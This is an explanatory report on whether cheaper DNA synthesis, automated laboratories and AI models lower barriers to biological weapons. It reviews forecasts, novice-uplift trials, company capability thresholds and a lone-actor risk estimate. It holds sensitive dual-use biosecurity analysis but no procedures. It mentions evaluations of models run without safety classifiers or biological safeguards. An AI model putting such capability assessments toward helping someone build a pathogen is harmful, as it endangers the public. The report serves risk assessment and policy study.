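A benchtop synthesizer is a machine about the size of a small fridge that makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Simple versions have been on sale since the 1980s, but they could make only very short pieces. Newer ones replace harsher chemicals with enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), which makes the machines easier to run and reduces toxic waste.

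Drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023) found that benchtop machines could reliably make pieces of DNA up to 200 bases long. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), put the limit at 120. Both figures are well short of a typical gene. IFP reported that the leading machine cost $292,000, while CFG now gives a price of about $200,000. IFP also listed two companies that had announced machines for gene-length DNA without giving a price or release date.

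IFP worked with professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to estimate when such machines will arrive. The last column of the table gives the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the forecasters thought there was about a 50% chance that the answer would fall outside that range.

| Question | Central forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| When will a machine make 5,000 base pairs? | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
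| When will a machine make 10,000 base pairs? | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| What will the cheapest 5,000-base-pair machine cost in 2030? | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| How many machines that can make 1,000 base pairs will have been sold by 2030? | 92 | 17 to 297 |
| How many that can make 5,000? | 54 | 11 to 172 |

In 2023, NTI had expected faster progress. It thought machines that could make 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs were very likely within two to five years, or between 2025 and 2028. The later forecast's central date falls at the end of that period.

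The forecast sales are surprisingly low. Fifty-four machines at $190,000 each would bring in only about $10 million worldwide. IFP gives good reasons to expect a small market. Central suppliers already sell DNA at or below cost and can adopt the same new technology, and a laboratory that buys a machine has to keep buying chemicals for it. Carlson likewise says that stand-alone machines have been hard to sell. But demand could grow quickly if biological design tools (AI models that propose new proteins or genes) give scientists many more designs to test, and IFP's experts increasingly saw synthesis as the bottleneck.

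A machine at that price is a large purchase for an individual but a modest one for a university or company, so people who already work in a laboratory will be the first to gain from it. NTI expects customers to value speed and, in some cases, keeping their sequences confidential. That confidentiality also worries security specialists, because a user who makes DNA in-house does not have to order it from a supplier that might check the order.

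NTI thinks that easy access to DNA of 5,000 to 7,000 base pairs would probably increase the potential for misuse by lowering one technical hurdle, but that someone trying to make a pathogen would still face significant difficulties after obtaining the DNA. A better DNA synthesis machine would therefore be most useful to someone who lacks only the DNA, who is much more likely to be a well-equipped expert than a beginner.

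### Contract and automated laboratories

Contract laboratories carry out experiments for paying customers, so a small company can send in a design and receive results without owning equipment or hiring anyone to use it. This makes it cheaper for ordinary businesses to enter the field. The laboratory's professional staff also see what each customer wants and can ask why.

Machines now do more of the laboratory work that people used to do by hand. Carlson describes a sequencing machine that can read over 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of a person's time to start each run. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report on a Boston biotechnology company whose scientists oversee robots in an automated laboratory. The company and OpenAI used the language model GPT-5 to help design experiments on making a protein. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at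 a new approach to biology* reports that the system ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40 per cent from an earlier benchmark.

No team could do that many tests by hand in that time. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against crediting the AI alone with the gains. The project also relied on a large automated laboratory that a company had already built. This kind of automation reduces the labour in each test by using far more equipment, so the infrastructure has grown, although the person who requests the experiment may never see it.

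AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in the journal *Nature* in November 2026, goes further. A user asks in ordinary language for an experiment. AI agents then plan it, choose the chemicals, write instructions for the instruments and assess the results, while robotic arms carry samples between instruments. Many earlier automated laboratories had a single objective and fairly simple equipment. AutoDNA connects more than 20 types of instrument, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026).

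The researchers tested AutoDNA in four ways.

- It stored digital information in DNA and recovered it exactly, in a run of 11,382 separate hardware operations.
- It made DNA with yields comparable to those that experts had achieved.
- It identified a known cancer mutation, which clinical testing had also found.
- It ran several procedures at once, 3.2 times faster than before.

The first result is impressive because tired or inexperienced people make mistakes in long sequences of operations. It also challenges the view that laboratory work always depends on manual skill.

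EconoTimes says that people only maintained the equipment, for instance by restocking supplies, but Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. All four demonstrations used only DNA or similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. Turner concludes that such systems can reduce the expertise their users need, but that the study neither shows that novices could do dangerous work nor measures how much the systems would help them.

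Somebody who makes a request to AutoDNA may need very little skill, but the laboratory as a whole needs a great deal. A person with no institution gains nothing from the system unless its owners let them use it, and the owners can still decide which experiments to run. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, has said that the system would need a dedicated safety and security plan.

People also have to check the results of automated work, because a robot can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct procedure. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper which reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory for materials research, had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper later had to be corrected, after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims.

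### A detergent enzyme on a budget

A harmless project shows how these changes affect total cost. Scientists often try to improve industrial enzymes, such as those that break down stains in laundry detergents. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Self-driving lab* describes how researchers there used AI and robots to improve two such enzymes.

Suppose a small company wants an enzyme that works better in cold water. It orders 100 versions of a gene, each 1,000 bases long, so it pays for 100,000 bases. It rents space in a shared laboratory, employs one scientist for most of a year, and sets aside money to repeat failed experiments. The figures below are invented, apart from the DNA prices. The first column uses Carlson's gene price for 2003, the second a rounded current price of $0.10 per base, and the third one-hundredth of the current price.

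| | DNA at $4 per base | DNA at $0.10 | DNA at $0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | $400,000 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Equipment and supplies | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Labour | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Failed attempts | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $590,000 | $200,000 | $190,100 |

The fall in DNA prices since 2003 cut the company's total budget by about two-thirds. A further hundredfold fall would cut it by only 4.95 per cent, because DNA now makes up just 5 per cent of the budget. If DNA accounts for a share *s* of the total and its price falls by a factor of *k*, the total falls by a fraction *s* × (1 − 1/*k*).

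Cheaper DNA transformed projects that need a lot of it, and made some of them possible for the first time. But most of the savings have already happened, and a new drop in the price per base is a poor guide to the cost of a whole project.

The calculation leaves out one indirect effect. If DNA is nearly free, the company can order many more versions of the gene at the start and may find a good one sooner. If that halved the cost of failed attempts, it would save $20,000, twice what the DNA now costs. But the company would still have to test the extra versions, which takes more labour or a robot.

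Access to a laboratory affects the company's costs much more than cheaper DNA does. The budget assumes that the company can rent laboratory space. Equipping its own laboratory for $500,000 would raise the total from $200,000 to $650,000. That $450,000 difference is about 45 times what the company would save from the hundredfold fall in the DNA price. A student with free use of a university laboratory would pay even less than the company. A $200,000 benchtop synthesizer costs as much as the DNA for 20 of these projects, so the company would be unlikely to buy one to save money.

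Access also depends on permission, which insiders usually already have. Low prices don't help people if suppliers refuse their orders or laboratories turn them away.

### Which requirements have fallen?

The material requirement has changed most. Scientists can now order DNA that once had to come from an organism, and can sometimes work from a written sequence instead of a sample. Fissile material has not become easier to obtain in the same way. Kevin Esvelt, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology biologist quoted by CSIS, told Congress in 2022 that biology resembles a world in which "weapons-grade plutonium can be mail-ordered". He is right that the supply has opened up, but the comparison overstates what a buyer receives. Plutonium is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain, whereas DNA is only a set of instructions, and the remaining hurdles NTI lists all come after the DNA arrives.

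The money needed has fallen too, mainly for projects in which DNA used to be the largest expense. DNA is now a small share of most budgets, so further savings must come from labour, equipment or fewer failures. The 200-fold fall in gene prices does not mean that the cost of a biological weapon has fallen by the same factor. OTA's estimate of less than $10 million, for instance, depended little on the price of synthetic DNA.

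People can now more easily use laboratory facilities they don't own, at least if they have a legitimate reason. The most capable facilities are larger and more complicated than before. Contract laboratories and systems like AutoDNA make much less difference to someone who has to work alone and in secret, because using them involves other people.

The need for skilled people has fallen least. Companies that sell finished genes have removed some routine work, and robots can remove more, but somebody still has to choose the right experiment, notice when it has gone wrong and work out why. Advanced biotechnologies do spread quickly, but to people who are already skilled. CFG cites a 2023 study which found that they pass from expert laboratories to skilled non-specialists in under five years, and projected that this would shorten to three and a half years by 2030.

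Biological work was already hard to detect, but mail-order DNA has made it more visible in one respect, because suppliers have a record of who ordered which sequence. Benchtop synthesizers could eliminate that record unless manufacturers build checks into them. IFP's forecasters expected only a few dozen of the more capable machines by 2030, so for the next few years most gene-length DNA will probably still come from companies that know who their customers are.

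## What does AI add for people with little training or few resources?

Cheaper DNA has mainly helped people who already know what to do with it. AI could give others some of that knowledge. A large language model (LLM), such as Claude or ChatGPT, can explain a method or suggest from a photograph why an experiment failed, at any hour and for very little money.

AI could change the threat in two ways. LLMs may let more people do what experts can already do, and biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genes, may extend what experts can do. An untrained individual would benefit mainly from LLMs, while a state or a well-staffed group could make more use of design tools.

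Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with AI than with other resources, so an LLM that repeats what is in a textbook gives little uplift to anyone who has the textbook. An early RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had teams plan attacks on paper, some with an LLM and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. LLMs have improved so much since then that the result is now mostly of historical interest.

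### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, LLMs were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether this ability would help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to find out.

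The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were novices at laboratory work but not representative of the public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI search summaries blocked. Both groups had a four-hour lesson in using LLMs before the assignment.

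The participants then worked on their own for eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory. They had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total. The LLM group could use versions of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block risky biological requests.

The study had five tasks: a liquid-measuring exercise, three core tasks that stood in for the main stages of laboratory work with viruses, and a final measurement. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included unnecessary items, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

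| Outcome | LLMs and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the core task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main measure in Active Site's trial was completion of all three core tasks. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, explains that failure at any one of them would mean failure at the whole. The LLMs made no detectable difference on this measure, and the group without them did very slightly better.

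There were signs of a modest benefit elsewhere. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and its members who grew cells successfully tended to do so about six days sooner by the researchers' measure. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly, and with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. The pattern across the smaller steps is more convincing, but it measures partial progress, which isn't enough for an attacker to succeed.

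The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Those companies benefit from a finding of little uplift. But the researchers registered their main measure before they started, and the funders had no authority over the design, so there is no particular reason to distrust the results.

### What the wide interval means

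Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, which is too few for a precise comparison. One more success in the LLM group would have made the two groups' success rates almost identical, and two more would have made the LLM group's rate nearly a fifth higher than the other group's.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of about 19 per cent with the internet alone and 40 per cent with LLMs. In a companion survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and skilled forecasters also overestimated both rates, predicting 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial was much less sensitive than planned. If LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed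 a tripling about a quarter of the time.

The researchers therefore did a further analysis after the trial, combining the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. This gives a steadier estimate, since a person who completes one task and half of another adds some information about both. The table shows success with LLMs divided by success without them, so 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
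|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A "typical" new task of the same kind, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

People often misread the last line, which is the trial's most quoted result. It is an estimate for a single task that nobody in the trial attempted, not for the whole sequence. The best estimate is that LLMs made success on such a task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of a quarter or a 2.6-fold increase. Under the statistical model, the probability of any benefit is about 86 per cent.

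The trial gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, from the models of mid-2025. It can't distinguish between no effect and a doubling, so it doesn't show that LLMs don't help novices in the laboratory. Whether a doubling would matter depends on how many people are trying and how likely they were to succeed without LLMs.

### A test of skill, with the infrastructure supplied

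Hong and colleagues gave the participants a building, equipment, materials, safety training and wages. They supplied nearly all the infrastructure and tested only whether AI could improve the participants' skill. The trial therefore doesn't show whether an LLM can help somebody with no laboratory find money, premises or supplies, or work without attracting attention.

The study was also easier than a real project because participants did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show that participants could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project on their own.

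The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home, ask questions on a forum or continue after the eighth week. A would-be attacker could therefore face easier or harder conditions than the participants did.

Usage records help explain the small effect. Participants in the LLM group sent about 23 prompts a day on average, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, and heavy users did no better than light ones on the cell-growing task. The models often gave wrong answers in one core task, choosing the right pieces of DNA. The LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

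Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Some physical skills are probably easier to learn by watching someone than by reading a description. Between weeks two and eight, people with access to LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

More than half of the group without LLMs learned to grow cells without a teacher. This surprised the researchers, because specialists had expected the task to depend on skills that people learn from a mentor. Five people completed all three core tasks without AI. These results give some support to the view that the protection from tacit knowledge is overrated, at least for basic techniques.

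The only other public laboratory studies have been very small or short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. With only a handful of participants, the pilot could reveal only an enormous effect, so it was mainly useful as a rehearsal for larger studies.

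### A much larger effect on a computer

Results look very different when the whole task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or exercises). Some novices could use several LLMs, and the rest had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

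Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This slightly overstates the effect, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5 per cent to about 18 per cent, which is close to the study's adjusted figures of about 5 per cent without LLMs and just over 17 per cent with them. Novices with LLMs were therefore about three and a half times as likely to get an answer right, still a very large improvement.

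Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology, novices scored 5.1 per cent without LLMs and 27.7 per cent with them, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. The scores are low because the marking is strict. A typical question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed at most about 6 per cent of the time, so the novices without LLMs may have done little better than chance.

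The comparison with experts is a bit unfair, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs. The result shows that a novice with an LLM can answer some questions better than a rushed expert, not that the novice has become an expert. Even with LLMs, novices who said they were completely certain were right only about 45 per cent of the time. A confident mistake that loses one mark in a written test may waste a week in a laboratory.

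The study also has weaknesses. It had only 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs, and 47 people with technical training did the programming exercises, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing LLMs, which most people lack. The effect is too large for these problems to account for all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

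In many of the tests, LLMs working alone scored higher than novices using LLMs, so the novices would often have done better by copying the LLM's answer. They sometimes rejected good advice or failed to ask for what they needed.

### Why both results can be true

The studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. An LLM can do nearly all the work of answering a written question, but in a laboratory it can only advise the novice, who still has to do the physical work.

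The time available also matters. A search that takes an LLM a minute might take a novice two days, which gives the LLM user a decisive advantage in a test that lasts a few hours, but over eight weeks the novice has time to do the search. One exercise in the study by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. When the organisers gave all the participants in a long virology exercise the key research paper, the LLM group's advantage disappeared, and it scored 53 per cent against 58 per cent for the others. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the part of the work at which LLMs helped most, but an error in the exercise's instructions makes the result less reliable.

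LLMs could triple novices' scores on a short written test but improve their success in the lab much less. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a novice must find the right instructions and then carry them out. After eight weeks with the internet, 80 per cent of novices have found the instructions, and 8 per cent of those carry them out successfully, so 6.4 per cent succeed overall. If LLMs raise the first figure to 95 per cent and leave the second unchanged, 7.6 per cent succeed. That is a relative improvement of less than a fifth, which a trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss.

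By this calculation, better answers from LLMs help a novice only until finding the answer stops being the main obstacle. For AI to make a large difference after that, LLMs would have to improve the bench work itself, for instance by watching through a camera and correcting mistakes as they happen, or the owners of an automated laboratory would have to let the novice use it.

### How much newer models change the picture

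Both studies used models from around mid-2025, which are now well out of date. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored about 44 per cent in April 2025, according to Götting and colleagues, who wrote the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports about 61 per cent for OpenAI's newest flagship model and 21.6 per cent for experts. The 61 per cent figure excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

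GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on that test, but lower on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no large jump in biological ability. Written tests may be becoming less useful as a warning, because models outscored the experts long ago and a few more points are little evidence of what a novice could do.

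For computer-based work, the 2025 result is probably an underestimate. Newer models contain more knowledge, and if novices learn when to trust them, the gap between a novice with an LLM and the LLM alone should narrow.

The laboratory result is harder to update for newer AI. Some of the failures in 2025 came from AI's wrong answers about DNA, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer such errors. Better models should therefore remove some obstacles, though they would do less for people who lacked the manual skill. Hong and colleagues say their estimate should not be treated as a worst case for the most advanced AI.

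No public trial of similar size seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026. Companies have added new tests, but most run on computers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used for its latest models. In one, the model estimates whether an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. In another, it invents new methods for making biological predictions. A third measures how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model can carry out on its own. A simulation can show whether a model plans well, but it leaves out spills, contamination and poor manual technique.

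Repeating the 2025 trial would be more useful than another written test, although it would be slow and expensive, and the models would again be old by the time it was published. The best version would include people with some laboratory training, whom both studies left out. They know enough to spot a bad answer and ask a better question, so they might gain more from AI than complete beginners do.

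### How the companies classify their models

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial. Anthropic and OpenAI both use two main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. Their exact definitions differ.

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could substitute for the rare expert talent that Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing a new weapon. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treats that model as having reached CB-1, as it had already done with the previous version, Claude Opus 5.

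When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 did too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that the tests behind such judgements would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

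These verdicts depend heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on exercises in which people worked with the model and concluded that it lacked strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical advice. These exercises are more realistic than a multiple-choice test, but their results depend on who takes part and how hard they try, and outsiders can't easily check them.

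OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", applies to models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, was the first product OpenAI placed in this category, according to Fortune (2025). The company's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also rated High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the next level, "Critical", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for the two levels.

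The lower ratings need not conflict with the laboratory trial, because a rating is a decision about precautions, not a measurement. OpenAI first used the High rating while the trial was under way, and the trial then found little uplift from models of the same period. When it gave the rating, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm, but it activated the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic leaves similar room for doubt by saying that it "treats" a model as having a capability.

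Such caution is reasonable because rating a model too high causes some inconvenience, while rating it too low could lead to many deaths. But it also means that a High or CB-1 rating doesn't prove that novices can now make biological weapons. The ratings for the higher thresholds could instead understate the risk, because "not crossed" may mean only that the testers found no convincing evidence. The companies also judge their own products, and they have commercial reasons to avoid a rating that would delay a release.

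### Tools that extend what experts can do

Many biological design tools learn patterns from large collections of protein or DNA sequences, much as the LLMs behind chatbots learn from text. They then propose new sequences or predict what a change would do. Scientists use them to design medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. RAND researchers cite a count of more than 1,100 biological design tools released since 2019.

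In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. About 300 designs were tested in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Such viruses do not infect people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that resist antibiotics.

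This was an advance, since earlier researchers who built viruses from synthetic DNA had mostly copied or modified existing genomes. But the viruses were very simple, and the designers started from a well-studied natural one. The team were specialists with a good laboratory, and about 95 per cent of the designs failed. The experiment is evidence that AI can extend what experts do, but it provides almost no evidence about novices. It also does not show that the same approach would work for the far more complicated relationship between a virus and a human body.

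Until recently, people needed programming skills and a good knowledge of biology to use these tools. LLM agents, which can carry out a series of actions on a computer rather than just answer questions, may change that. In a June 2026 RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested agents based on seven leading LLMs.

Many of the agents scored around 80 per cent on questions about which tool suits a given function, but all of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it needed. Lee and colleagues then asked the agents to operate two design tools on simple exercises. The agents often succeeded, but most did not do so consistently. Many of the failures came from mishandling data or making mistakes while working unsupervised. Several of the commercial models often refused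 to take part.

Expertise may still matter when people use AI agents. Lee and colleagues wrote some of the instructions with more biological detail, to imitate a more knowledgeable user, but this did not reliably improve the results. An expert may therefore find it hard to predict what will help an agent. A novice would probably find it harder, and might not notice if the output was wrong.

Lee and colleagues conclude that AI agents could lower the expertise needed to use design tools, and that researchers should now test how well the agents design things. They tested only the first stages, so their results do not show that an agent could guide a novice to a useful design. Newer models show signs of stronger ability. In one of SecureBio's tests, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI model from the papers that describe it, which is skilled computational work that until recently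 would have needed a specialist. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards achieved between 78 and 107 per cent of the published performance, depending on the task.

The same AI agent could help more people use biological design tools and help experts achieve more with them. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that leading AI models may substantially reduce the expertise people need to use advanced biological tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes the same point, and adds that experts can use agents to try many more designs than before.

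There is less evidence about experts, because no public trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates did significantly better at written planning exercises with the model than with the internet alone, although the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. Experts already have more of what a project needs, so the same advice may help them more than it would help a novice.

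### What still requires a laboratory

A computer-generated design is a prediction, so someone still has to make it, keep it in good condition and test whether it works as predicted. King and colleagues could not tell in advance which 16 of their designs would work, so they had to build and test hundreds. Better models should reduce the number of failures, but the more unusual a design is, the less data there is for a model to learn from and the more testing the design is likely to need.

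AI agents can run a design tool many thousands of times for little money. Each physical test takes materials, equipment and days or weeks while organisms grow. As design gets cheaper, testing becomes a larger share of the total cost, just as labour and equipment did when the price of DNA fell. This favours institutions with large or automated laboratories over people working at home.

AI can still save money for people with few resources. In the invented budget for a detergent enzyme, labour and failed attempts made up $140,000 of the $200,000. If good advice from an LLM cut both by a quarter, the project would cost $35,000 less, a saving of more than three times the cost of the DNA. Equipment and supplies would still cost $50,000, and the project would still need a laboratory willing to take the work.

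## How likely is an attack by an individual, and how do lower barriers change the odds?

Laboratory trials and written tests measure what people can do with AI. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, which no trial can measure. Estimates therefore come from multiplying several numbers, and the least certain is how many people would try.

### A tiny share of a very large number

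*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a standard risk-assessment formula, in which expected harm equals the rate of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. For individuals, the rate of attempts is the number of people who could make a serious attempt times the share of them who would try in a given year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people could make such an attempt and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That would mean an average of one attempt a decade. If better tools raised the number of capable people to 10 million and the chance of each one trying stayed the same, there would be about ten attempts a year. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, a successful attack would happen about once a decade.

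In a 2026 essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with the related idea that few people now both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but that AI could give the skills to those with the motive.

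The arithmetic is sound, but the numbers in it depend on each other. People who need an AI assistant's help will probably fail more often than experts, though more people may try once the task looks feasible. Ten times as many capable people could therefore raise the risk by much less than ten times, or by more than ten times.

### Righetti's estimate

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) gives a number for every step of his risk estimate. He defines lone actors as individuals or groups of up to five who take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as a contagious outbreak that causes more than 10,000 extra deaths within three years. His estimate therefore excludes states, larger groups and attacks like the anthrax letters, and he suggests treating it as a lower bound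 on the total biological risk from AI.

He estimates that a lone actor currently has a 0.15% chance of causing an epidemic in any given year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI crosses two thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, the estimate rises to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 4% at the lower rate and about 26% at the higher one.

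One threshold is for skill, and AI would cross it if a randomised trial found that its help raised the share of science graduates who complete a full virology project in a laboratory within three months by 10 percentage points. The other is for planning, and AI would cross it if a panel of judges chosen by the US national security community rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory on average.

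The table gives his central figures for three groups of people. Where a cell has two values, the second applies after AI has crossed both thresholds.

| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
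| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

Righetti then assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. When AI crosses the thresholds, the number of people who could make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are graduates, who he thinks are much less likely than specialists to try.

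Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year now and 0.6% after AI crosses the thresholds, with ranges of 0.01% to 1% and 0.1% to 3.3%. The specialists included Kathleen Vogel, who has long criticised alarmist accounts of biotechnology, although the individual answers are anonymous. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates and reasoning, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges that didn't overlap.

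### Two traps in the published figures

The summary table in Righetti mislabels the 67% and 33% as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that specialists get caught twice as often as amateurs. In the body of the work, the same figures are success rates. Of the about 33,000 specialists who could do the laboratory work, the calculation carries forward two-thirds, or 22,000, rather than the 11,000 who would remain if two-thirds had been stopped.

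Multiplying the published figures together also doesn't give the published results. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000. Righetti gave each quantity a range instead of a single value, then had a computer draw a value from every range and multiply them, 100,000 times. The 2,000 is the median of those results, while the 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull far above the median. Multiplying a mix of medians and averages doesn't give the median or the average of the result.

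A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use average deaths rather than the median, because the average reflects the rare, enormous outcomes that make up most of what it is paying to avoid. If the simulated results follow a log-normal curve, a common shape when many uncertain quantities are multiplied, the average is about four times the median. Although nearly every year would have no deaths, the average would then be roughly 8,000 a year now and nearly 60,000 after AI crosses both thresholds, compared with published medians of 2,000 and 14,000.

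### The assumption that matters most

The estimated number of graduates with enough money ranges from 10 million to 40 million, a factor of four, while the estimated share of specialists who would try an attack in a given year ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. Righetti says his results are so uncertain mainly because of this uncertainty about intent and the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. The death toll affects only the estimate of harm, so uncertainty about intent matters more for estimating how likely an attack is.

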